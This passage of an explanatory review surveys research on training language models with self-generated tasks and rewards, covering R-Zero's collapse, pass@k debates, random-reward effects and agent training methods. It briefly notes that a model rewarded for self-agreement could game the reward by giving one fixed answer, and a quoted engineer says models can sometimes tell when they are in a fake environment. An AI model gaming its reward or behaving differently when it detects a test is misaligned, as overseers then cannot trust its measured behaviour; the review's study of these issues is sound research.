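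R-Zero's design makes unreliable labels hard to avoid. It rewards the challenger most for questions that the model gets right about half the time, which are ideal for training when an answer key supplies the label. But R-Zero takes its labels from majority votes, and when only five of ten answers agree, the label is in doubt. The challenger is therefore rewarded most for the questions with the least reliable labels. Absolute Zero avoids this conflict because Python determines the correct answers.

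### Rise and collapse

Huang and colleagues found that the gains didn't last. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round. Qwen3-4B-Base improved for three rounds, then its score fell from 49.1 to 46.5 in the fourth.

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds to find out why. Qwen3-4B-Base's score rose from 46.2 to a peak of 49.1 in the third round, then fell to 34.6 by the tenth. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol to examine samples of 200 questions and found two problems.

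Many of the questions had no proper answer, because they left out a condition or contradicted themselves. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that passed the filter on agreement, only 27.6% were valid. This is probably because a flawed question often splits the solver's answers, which puts it in the middle range that the filter accepts. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to remove bad questions, since responses to them would agree very little.

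To test whether such questions do harm, Li and colleagues trained the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. One version contained 507 invalid questions, and the other contained repaired copies of them. The model averaged 46.5 after training on the version with invalid questions and 49.9 after training on the repaired version.

The challenger's questions also became more repetitive. The five most common question types made up 17% of the training set in the first round and 69% in the fifth. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares wording, so the challenger could avoid it by rephrasing a question or changing its numbers. The penalty's clustering method split the most common type into 22 groups.

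By the tenth round, the majority answer, which the solver used as its training label, was correct for only 2% of valid questions, counting missing or unresolved answers as wrong.

Methods other than R-Zero also collapse. In slides for the machine learning conference ICLR, Gao, Zhang and colleagues report that every method they tested that takes its reward from the model itself improves at first and then declines. Early on, a model's confident answers tend to be correct, so rewarding confidence also rewards correctness. Once confidence no longer goes with correctness, more training makes the model surer of its mistakes. Rewarding agreement among the model's own answers has the same weakness, because a model that answered 7 to every question would earn full marks.

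Gao and colleagues found that small datasets are safer because they change the model's behaviour only locally. This may be why TTRL, which trains on a few dozen or a few hundred questions, is more stable than R-Zero, which generates thousands of new ones every round. They also suggest using the number of training steps before the collapse to estimate how well a model is likely to respond to ordinary reinforcement learning.

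### How far self-judgment falls short of true answers

R-Zero's collapse could be due to its questions as much as its labels. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, separated the two by keeping the questions fixed and valid. They used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, A says "B is a knave" and B says "We are both knights". If A were a knave, B would be a knight and B's statement would be true, but then A would also be a knight, which is a contradiction. So A is a knight and B is a knave. A program generates the puzzles so that each has exactly one solution, and adding people makes them harder.

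Google's Gemma 3 models wrote several solutions to each puzzle and then judged every solution several times. Solutions that a model consistently judged correct became preferred responses, those it consistently judged incorrect became rejected responses, and the rest were left out. The model then trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses by direct preference optimization. For comparison, Qi and colleagues ran the same training with judgments based on the true solutions.

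The table shows accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles with two to eight people. It solved 31.0% before training.

| Training puzzles | The model's own judgments | True solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three people | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| Two to five people, mixed | 41.1% | 48.8% |
| Two or three people, then four or five | 44.8% | 53.3% |

Self-judgment helped in every row, but true solutions helped more. Qi and colleagues put the gap at 8 to 13 points by comparing their self-trained models with the best result from true solutions, 53.3%. Comparing the results row by row gives a gap of 6 to 8.5 points. The self-judgment figures are also the best of several settings for how consistent the judgments had to be, which slightly favours self-judgment.

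More rounds of self-judgment didn't close the gap. After three rounds on the easiest puzzles, the model reached 44.1%, and most of the gain came in the first round. But when it judged its own work on the easy puzzles and then trained with true solutions on the harder ones, it reached 53.3%, the same as with true solutions throughout. At least in this experiment, the model didn't need true solutions to the easy puzzles.

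Model size made a large difference. A 1-billion-parameter model went from 7.8% to 8.4% at best with its own judgments, compared with 12.5% with true solutions. When the 12-billion-parameter model also revised solutions it had judged wrong and trained on the before and after versions, it rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% with true solutions. This comparison slightly favors self-judgment, because the model with true solutions got no revisions. Still, it suggests that larger models may need answer keys less, and 12 billion parameters is small by current standards.

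Self-judgment helped less on more varied questions. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from OpenThoughts, some of which ask for proofs or scientific explanations, raised its score on 500 MATH problems from 75.8% to 77.4% and left its GSM8K score unchanged. Qi and colleagues think the model couldn't reliably tell sound reasoning from reasoning that was plausible but flawed. In their puzzle experiments, training raised the accuracy of single attempts but hardly changed the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, so it mostly made the model more consistent at what it could already do.

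They also tested the models Zhao and colleagues had released. The Absolute Zero model trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder solved 40.1% of the hardest MATH problems and 8.5% of the logic puzzles. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had no such training, solved 49.7% and 18.1%. The two models differ in too many ways for a fair test of Absolute Zero, but good scores on one set of tests evidently don't guarantee good reasoning elsewhere.

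### Making the gains last

Li and colleagues' own method, R-Quest, ran for ten rounds without collapsing. Before the loop begins, the solver learns to reply "INVALID" to flawed questions. The challenger is then penalised for any question that the solver marks invalid in more than half of its responses. A frozen copy of the base model also compares each question with eight others from the same batch, and the challenger gets no reward if the question is the same type as one of them.

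With these changes, at least 94% of the questions were valid from the fourth round on. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 51.9 in the tenth round, 17.3 points above R-Zero at the same stage. Performance still collapsed in later rounds when Li and colleagues removed the validity check, but declined only mildly when they removed the repetition check. Stricter repetition checks lowered scores, perhaps because they also blocked harder versions of familiar questions.

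R-Quest prevented the decline, but its score didn't grow steadily. Its best score in the first five rounds was 51.6, and the next five raised that by just 0.3 points. It also had outside help, since the solver learned from GPT-5.6-Sol's labels to recognise invalid questions, and a tenth of its training data in every round came from that labelled set. The initial training on these labels raised the score by only 0.9 points on its own, so it mainly helped by keeping the later questions valid.

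Other teams bring back a little human data. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) puts a few human examples in the challenger's prompt and mixes human questions into the solver's training. *D²Evo* (2026) bases each new question on one from an existing dataset, and finds that majority labels agree more often with GPT-5.2's answers as training continues, even though the questions get harder. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) starts from a small set of labelled problems and also reports that label accuracy rises from round to round. Label accuracy fell in R-Zero, so a small amount of reliable data seems to help a lot in keeping self-made labels accurate.

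### What "zero data" means

| Human input | Absolute Zero | TTRL | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Through Qwen2.5 or Llama | Through Qwen, Llama and other models | Through Qwen3 or Llama |
| Problems | One trivial program | The test questions | None |
| Answers | None; Python computes them | None; majority vote | None; majority vote |
| Reasoning examples | None added | None added | None added |
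| Judgments of quality | None | None | None |
| Verifier or environment | Python, three task types and safety rules | Answer matching | Answer matching, limits on agreement and a repetition penalty |

The "zero data" in the titles of *Absolute Zero* and *R-Zero* means that people supplied no dataset of tasks for this stage of training. Both methods still depend on a base model pretrained on human text. The Coder version of Qwen2.5-7B scored lower in mathematics than the plain version before Absolute Zero training (23.9 against 27.5) but slightly higher afterwards (39.1 against 38.4). Zhao and colleagues think its stronger coding skills explain its larger gain. People also built the Python interpreter and chose the three kinds of task that Absolute Zero uses, and they decided that R-Zero's challenger should write mathematics questions, whose answers are easy to compare.

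Yang and colleagues place TTRL at L2 on their ladder, because its questions still come from people, and place both Absolute Zero and R-Zero at L3. But Absolute Zero's rewards are much more reliable than R-Zero's, because they depend on a tool that people made long before the training began.

Deciding when to stop training R-Zero also requires human answers. The solver's answers can become more consistent while their accuracy falls, so the rewards don't clearly indicate a collapse. Huang and colleagues, and later Li and colleagues, detected the decline by testing the model on benchmarks with known answers.

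## Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Training on logic puzzles mostly made Qi and colleagues' models more consistent at what they could already do. If reinforcement learning only has this effect, the skill still comes from the human text used in pretraining, and the model is not making the kind of discoveries that Silver and Sutton expect from experience. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning does more than this, mostly using a measure called pass@k.

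### How pass@k works

A model's pass@k on a problem is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, this is $1-(1-p)^k$. Researchers don't know $p$, so they sample $n$ attempts, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all groups of $k$ attempts that contain no correct attempt. Suppose a model makes four attempts at Beth's problem and one is correct. The four attempts form six pairs, and three of those pairs leave out the correct attempt, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. A model's score on a test is its average pass@k over the test's problems.

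Suppose two models take a test with two problems. Model A has a 5% chance of solving each problem in one attempt. Model B has a 90% chance on the first problem and no chance on the second.

| | $k=1$ | $k=14$ | $k=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 51% | 96% |
| Model B | 45% | 50% | 50% |

Model B is much more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but only Model A can solve both problems. If training turned Model A into Model B, the usual score would rise from 5% to 45% even though the model could no longer solve one of the problems.

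### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025) that something like this happens in practice. For mathematics, they compared five base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning: Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used six tests, from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME, and sampled between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested programming and questions about images.

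The trained models did better at $k=1$, but the base models caught up as $k$ grew and usually overtook them. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$. On the AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others. Pass@1 rose during training while pass@256 fell:

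| Training steps | 0 | 150 | 300 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| pass@256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% | 63.9% |

The curves don't always cross, though. Yue and colleagues compared models trained with six reinforcement learning algorithms, and three scored slightly above the base model at $k=256$ on these 821 problems. On 500 MATH problems, all six did, scoring 96.4% to 97.4% against the base model's 96.2%. These differences are small, so the safer conclusion is that training barely changed which problems the model could solve.

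*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this with a smaller test on 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

To find out whether the trained model's reasoning was new, Yue and colleagues measured the perplexity of its responses under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the fine-tuning loss in the first section, so a text to which the model gives high probability has low perplexity. They collected 16 responses from each model to each of two AIME problems. Under the base model, the trained model's responses had about the same perplexity as the most typical of the base model's own. Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning was already in the base model.

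Two problems are too few to support such a broad conclusion. Perplexity is also an average over all the tokens, so a single original idea could easily go unnoticed. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token that the base model gives a one-in-a-million chance, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's output, had a different effect. DeepSeek had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning from R1, and the resulting model stayed well above the base model at every $k$. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that distillation can introduce new reasoning while current reinforcement learning can't. But the new reasoning came partly from reinforcement learning, because that is how R1 had learned much of its own.

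Yue and colleagues don't think the limit is permanent. They suggest that a language model has so many possible responses that it has to rely on its pretraining to find sensible ones, and that responses that depart from its pretraining are usually nonsense and earn no reward. They think better exploration might help, as might agents that interact with an environment over many steps, for which they cite Silver and Sutton.

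### Lucky guesses, short training and familiar tasks

A large $k$ gives a model many chances to guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had at least one sound solution to five of six problems, and the trained model to four of six. The curves also cross on programming problems, where a program is unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

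Their standard for a sound solution was sometimes generous. They print two of the base model's AIME solutions as examples of correct reasoning. In one, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel when it subtracts one total from the other, so the answer is right. The model wasn't purely guessing, because its method is valid, but a careful marker would not call the solution correct.

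Another objection is that the training was too short. Yue and colleagues' own run lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. *ProRL*, published a month after their paper, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). But more steps don't guarantee this, since pass@256 kept falling in Yue and colleagues' run.

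The tests may also have been too familiar to reveal new skills. Qwen2.5-7B could already solve 96% of the MATH problems within 256 attempts, which left very few for reinforcement learning to make newly solvable.

### New skills from old ones

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, made this last objection and tested it on tasks that a model could not have seen. They wrote 25 short functions with meaningless names, each of which changes a string of letters. For example, `func_16` removes repeated neighbouring letters, and `func_15` puts marks around each letter. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned what each function does by training on its own correct solutions. It then had to combine functions without seeing their definitions. In `func_15(func_16("aab"))`, "aab" first becomes "ab" and then "«a»«b»".

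The researchers continued training in three ways and tested the results on combinations of functions that this second stage had not used:

| Further training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on correct attempts at pairs | 15% | 2.6% at most |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

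With reinforcement learning that included pairs, accuracy on four functions also rose, from 1% to 15%. On five functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points at $k=1$ to about 25 points at $k=1{,}024$. This is the opposite of Yue and colleagues' result, in which the lead shrank and then reversed.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of the game solved 17% of puzzles with three numbers, and 35% after reinforcement learning on combinations of string functions but not on Countdown. A model that had never learned the basics failed completely.

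Models seem to need practice at combining skills as well as at each skill separately. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills improved each one but rarely helped with problems that needed two together. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of ordinary mathematics problems into longer ones and trained models on those. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% when trained on the original problems.

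Abdulsalam and colleagues controlled the pretraining as well. They trained a small model from scratch on a game in which rules replace strings of letters with single letters. For example, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The pretraining text contained only single steps like these. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, the step-by-step solution was too long to fit within that limit.

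On the two hardest groups of problems, with 16 in each, the pretrained model solved none in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had invented shortcuts, such as going directly from "bae" to "a". These became common after about 5,000 rounds of training and overtook single steps after about 12,500, so a short run would have missed them.

Fine-tuning on successful attempts, as in STaR, improved faster at first and then stalled. It produced plenty of shortcuts too, but most were invalid. Fine-tuning trains the model to copy any bad step in a successful attempt, while GRPO makes that step less likely if it is more common in failed attempts than in successful ones.

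The researchers found similar shortcuts when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved circuits whose step-by-step solution was too long, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with only 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four levels of difficulty. It also used one kind of shortcut that training had never required.

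The token limit exaggerates these results a little. The original models failed partly because they ran out of tokens, and they might have solved some of the problems slowly with a higher limit. Still, finding a valid shortcut that nobody demonstrated is more than repeating a known solution.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, saw no new strategies in a similar experiment. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both, then used reinforcement learning to train it on longer puzzles. Models taught one method levelled off at about 50% or 60%, while the model taught both reached at least 95% by learning when to use each. However, the two methods already covered every puzzle, and the experiment had nothing like Abdulsalam and colleagues' token limit to force the models to find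 another.

### Problems at the edge of a model's ability

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They pretrained small models on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve, then varied the difficulty of the problems used for reinforcement learning.

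On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 points when the model trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which it could occasionally solve after pretraining. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations didn't bring the same gains, because the model almost never solved them.

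Pretraining also determined which word-problem settings the model could learn. Zhang and colleagues kept one setting rare in the pretraining data and used only its simplest examples. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to solve harder problems in that setting when these examples made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when they made up 0.1% or none of it.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is $0.5^{50}$, or about one in a quadrillion, so no realistic number of attempts would find it. If training raises the chance for each step to 95%, the chance for the whole proof is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it sometimes got right before, but the model can now write a proof that was practically impossible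 for it.

### A curriculum with a teacher's help

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to move this edge deliberately. Each of their three rounds has three steps:

1. The model attempts every training problem 256 times, which shows which problems it solves easily, rarely or never.
2. A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the model solves rarely or never, and the model is fine-tuned on them.
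3. The model trains with GRPO on a range of problems chosen to be hard but not hopeless.

They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on MATH and on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Their training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the starting models failed to solve 538 test problems in 256 attempts, and the trained models solved 226 of these. The trained models left 350 problems unsolved, including 38 that the starting models had solved.

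The improvement may have come from the teacher's solutions rather than from reinforcement learning. Each model also trained on 60 to 103 of these solutions, and distillation was the only method that clearly widened coverage in Yue and colleagues' tests. Cai and colleagues don't report results for a model trained only on the teacher's solutions. They also calculate that a model that fails a problem 256 times could still have as high as a 1.2% chance of solving it on each attempt, so these failures don't prove that the model can't solve it.

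Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek had already trained to reason, got 0% on the 2024 AIME at $k=1$. At $k=256$ it solved 78.2% of the MATH problems, while the base model Qwen2.5-7B solved 94.1%. The test may have cut its answers short, in which case some of the gains could come from learning to finish before the cutoff. The paper's figures also conflict in places. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reported pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the paper counts 86.

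On Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning beat the curriculum on two of the three tests and raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%. The curriculum did much better on Llama, where ordinary training had lowered all three scores.

### Why Qwen learned and Llama didn't

If reinforcement learning builds on what a model already does, the choice of base model should matter a great deal. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B the same training on Countdown, a game of combining numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at 30%.

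The researchers looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking results, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting smaller goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before training. To test whether this explained the difference, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions with these habits, and fine-tuned Llama on them before reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen.

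Solutions with the right habits but wrong answers worked just as well. Solutions with filler text in place of reasoning did not help, so the benefit didn't come from writing longer responses. Llama also caught up with Qwen after further pretraining on mathematical web pages selected and rewritten to emphasise the habits.

So the useful human contribution here was examples of how people work through a problem, rather than correct solutions. The evidence comes from only one game and two small models, but it fits Kou and colleagues' finding that OLMo-3 began writing "wait" in late pretraining, before reinforcement learning strengthened the habit.

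### Gains from random rewards

The base model can matter so much that the rewards seem to matter little. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. According to Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, an early version of the paper also reported a gain of 24.6 points from rewarding wrong answers.

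A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so its effects should cancel out on average. The research team's later summary of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effects that remain to a bias in GRPO that strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Clipping can create this bias when it limits how much each token's probability can rise. If the limit is 1.2 times the old probability, a token that starts at 1% reaches it at 1.2%, but a token that starts at 90% never does, because 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%. Common choices therefore have more room to grow than rare ones. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its reasoning in the style of a Python program, and its answers tend to be better when it does. Random rewards made it write this way more often.

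The model may also have seen the test problems during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes an experiment in which models saw the first 60% of each MATH problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. Only correct rewards gave stable gains on a test with new problems, and the benefit of random rewards largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Qwen's developers had acknowledged possible overlap with MATH. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that random rewards push the model towards recalling stored answers instead of working them out.

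Memorised answers can't explain every improvement. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an intermediate version of OLMo-2, an earlier open model from the makers of OLMo-3, on strings of random tokens instead of questions, and gave random rewards. When each string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The training included no real questions or correct answers, so the ability must have come from earlier training. Shao and colleagues had seen little or no benefit for OLMo-2, so the effect evidently depends on the version of the model and the training setup.

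Chandak and colleagues make a more basic criticism of such studies. Showing a base model a few worked examples can raise its score without any training, so reinforcement learning should at least raise it by more. Otherwise, the training may only have taught the model to answer in the expected way.

These findings cast doubt on other results that rely on Qwen2.5-Math and older tests, including TTRL's large gain on MATH. A comparison with random rewards, or a test written after the model's training cutoff, would show how much of such a gain comes from the reward. Yuan and colleagues' string functions avoid the problem because no pretraining text could have contained the answers.

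### The mathematical proofs of 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* The computer-checked proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In December, an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, with a five-page counterexample.

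No pretraining text contained these proofs, so a model that learned from human writing can go beyond what people have proved. This rules out the simplest version of the claim that human data limits what a model can do. But we can't tell from the proofs whether reinforcement learning took the models beyond their base models, because pretraining, reinforcement learning and the number of attempts could all have contributed.

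Making more attempts helps a great deal when a computer can recognise a correct proof. If each agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding one, at least one of 10,000 independent agents would almost certainly succeed. Real agents share work and make similar mistakes, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows that a model could find a proof even if most of its attempts fail.

Search still needs a capable model. In Tsoukalas and colleagues' tests, smaller Gemini models solved none of the Erdős problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had both better pretraining and better reinforcement learning, so this comparison can't separate their effects either.

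Public accounts of the Navier–Stokes proof describe the agents, the time they took and the checking of the result, but give much less detail about the model's training data or how much reinforcement learning it had. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the proof's key idea after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied part of the strategy.

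Researchers at AI companies have more evidence than they publish. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, says that models already generalise from reinforcement learning in practice. Outsiders can't check this on the models that produced the proofs without access to their base models. OpenAI or Anthropic could check by giving the base model and the finished model the same new problem, proof checker and number of attempts. This would be a pass@k test with a very large $k$, and the proof checker would reject lucky guesses.

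## Agents that learn from their actions, and the people who build their tasks

A mathematics problem ends in one answer or proof, which a program can often check at once. The agents that Silver and Sutton propose would act in the world for long periods and learn from what happens. Even an agent that only books a trip or repairs a program may take hundreds of steps, and each step changes the situation it faces next. Training such agents is harder than training a model to solve GSM8K, and it has created a lot of new work for people.

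### When the result comes hundreds of steps later

Suppose a coding agent takes 200 steps to fix a bug. At step 40 it tries to use a tool that doesn't exist and gets an error message, but the final program passes its tests. GRPO gives the whole attempt a single advantage, so training makes the useless step more likely along with the useful ones. If one bad step had caused the program to fail, training would have made many sensible steps less likely too. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps deserve the credit or blame.

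Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes this problem in attempts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Composer is the coding model of Cursor, an AI code editor that SpaceX has since bought and renamed Grok Build, according to DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build*. For a mistake like the one at step 40, Cursor inserts a short hint just before it, such as a list of the available tools. The hint makes the model less likely to choose the missing tool. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint, for that message only. The final reward still applies to the whole attempt.

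Some environments give no clear result. A website may accept a form without showing whether the agent filled in every field correctly. The agent also sees only part of what its actions affect, such as a web page but not the database behind it. Yang and colleagues say this is common with apps, software tools and conversations.

An agent in training also needs an environment to act in, such as a website, a file system or a simulated customer. The environment must respond to whatever the agent does and be able to reset to the same starting point for the next attempt. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that these environments have to resemble a user's computer as closely as possible, partly because the model can sometimes tell when it is in a fake one.

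### Early Experience: trying what the expert didn't do

When there is no reward, developers usually fall back on imitation and fine-tune the model on records of an expert doing the task. But these records cover only the situations the expert encountered. Once the model makes a mistake the expert never made, it has no example of how to recover, and further mistakes become more likely.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, looked for a method between imitation and reinforcement learning. At each step of an expert's record, the agent tries several other actions and saves the results. Suppose a customer wants a shirt for under \$20. The expert clicks on a blue shirt for \$15, and the agent tries clicking on a red one for \$30. Zhang and colleagues tested two ways to learn from the results.

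In implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict what follows each action, including the actions the expert didn't take. This uses the ordinary fine-tuning loss, but the text to reproduce is a description of the next situation $s'$:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \log p_\theta(s' \mid s, a),$$

where $s$ is the current situation and $a$ is the action. After this, the model trains on the expert's actions as usual.

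In self-reflection, the model sees the expert's action, the alternatives and all of their results, and explains why the expert's choice was better. Here it might write that the red shirt is over budget. It then trains to write this explanation followed by the expert's action. As in STaR's hinted retry, the model knows the right choice in advance, but it also sees the results of the wrong choices, which makes a large difference. When the model explained expert actions without seeing any alternatives, its success rate in an online shop was 25.0%, compared with 47.3% for plain imitation. Zhang and colleagues suspect that those explanations contained invented facts.

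They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in eight environments. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's success rates in percent, except for SearchQA, where the score measures overlap with the correct answer.

| Environment | Expert demonstrations | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks in text | 21,031 steps, supplied with the benchmark | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
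| ScienceWorld, laboratory tasks in text | 14,506 steps, supplied with the benchmark | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner, trips with a budget | 45 annotated plans | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3, software tools | 125 runs | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench, customer service | 452 runs by a Llama model | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA, questions needing several searches | 2,082 runs by a search model | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
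| WebShop, online shopping | 1,571 runs by people | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite, tasks on realistic websites | 554 runs by leading agents | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods beat imitation in every environment with all three models. For Llama-3.1-8B, world modelling added about 5 points on average and self-reflection about 7. Self-reflection helped most on tasks with long plans and many constraints, such as TravelPlanner. On realistic websites, the best of these models still failed more than 90% of the time.

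The methods get more out of each demonstration. In ALFWorld, trying eight alternatives per step turned the 21,031 expert steps into 189,279 examples for world modelling. On WebShop, the methods beat imitation of all 1,571 demonstrations with an eighth of them, or about 200 shopping trips. On ALFWorld, they needed half of the demonstrations to beat imitation of the full set.

Three of the environments can also supply rewards, so Zhang and colleagues continued training there with GRPO. On WebShop, Llama-3.1-8B reached 80.5% when it started from imitation and 91.4% when it started from world modelling. With GRPO alone it reached 0.8%, presumably because it almost never succeeded at the start and so had almost nothing to learn from. On two of the four sets of search questions, Qwen2.5-7B ended with a higher score when it started from imitation than from either new method (47.7 against 45.9 and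 46.5 on one set, 61.6 against 54.6 and 55.4 on the other), although Zhang and colleagues say that the new methods' lead over imitation never reversed during this stage.

Early Experience uses no rewards in training, but rewards helped to choose many of the demonstrations. For Tau-Bench, SearchQA and WebArena, Zhang and colleagues kept only successful runs, which requires a way to check success. The method also assumes that the expert's action is the best one. A model that learns to justify the expert's choices can copy them more reliably, but it would need a reward to discover that another choice was better.

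### CoT-Factory: reasoning for recorded actions

Records of actions often contain no reasoning at all, which is a more severe form of the gap in GSM8K's polished solutions. People's clicks and code changes come without explanations, and companies often hide the chains of thought of their strongest models. In *CoT-Factory*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how training on such records affects performance on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks for agents that type commands into a computer. Qwen3.5-4B completed 18.4% of the tasks before any further training, and 3.3% after training on recorded actions without the reasoning.

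Zhu and colleagues trained another model to supply the missing reasoning:

1. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reads a record up to a certain step, then writes its own reasoning and its own next action. It did this at 70,724 steps.
2. A copy of Qwen3.5-4B learns the reverse task, which is to write the reasoning when it is given the record and the action.
3. This model then writes reasoning for the actions in the records that lack it.
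4. A checking model picks out each problem and plan in the reasoning and compares it with what the agent had seen by that point. If the reasoning fails, the writer tries again, up to eight times.

The writer never sees what happened after the action, so it can't justify a choice by a result that the agent didn't yet know.

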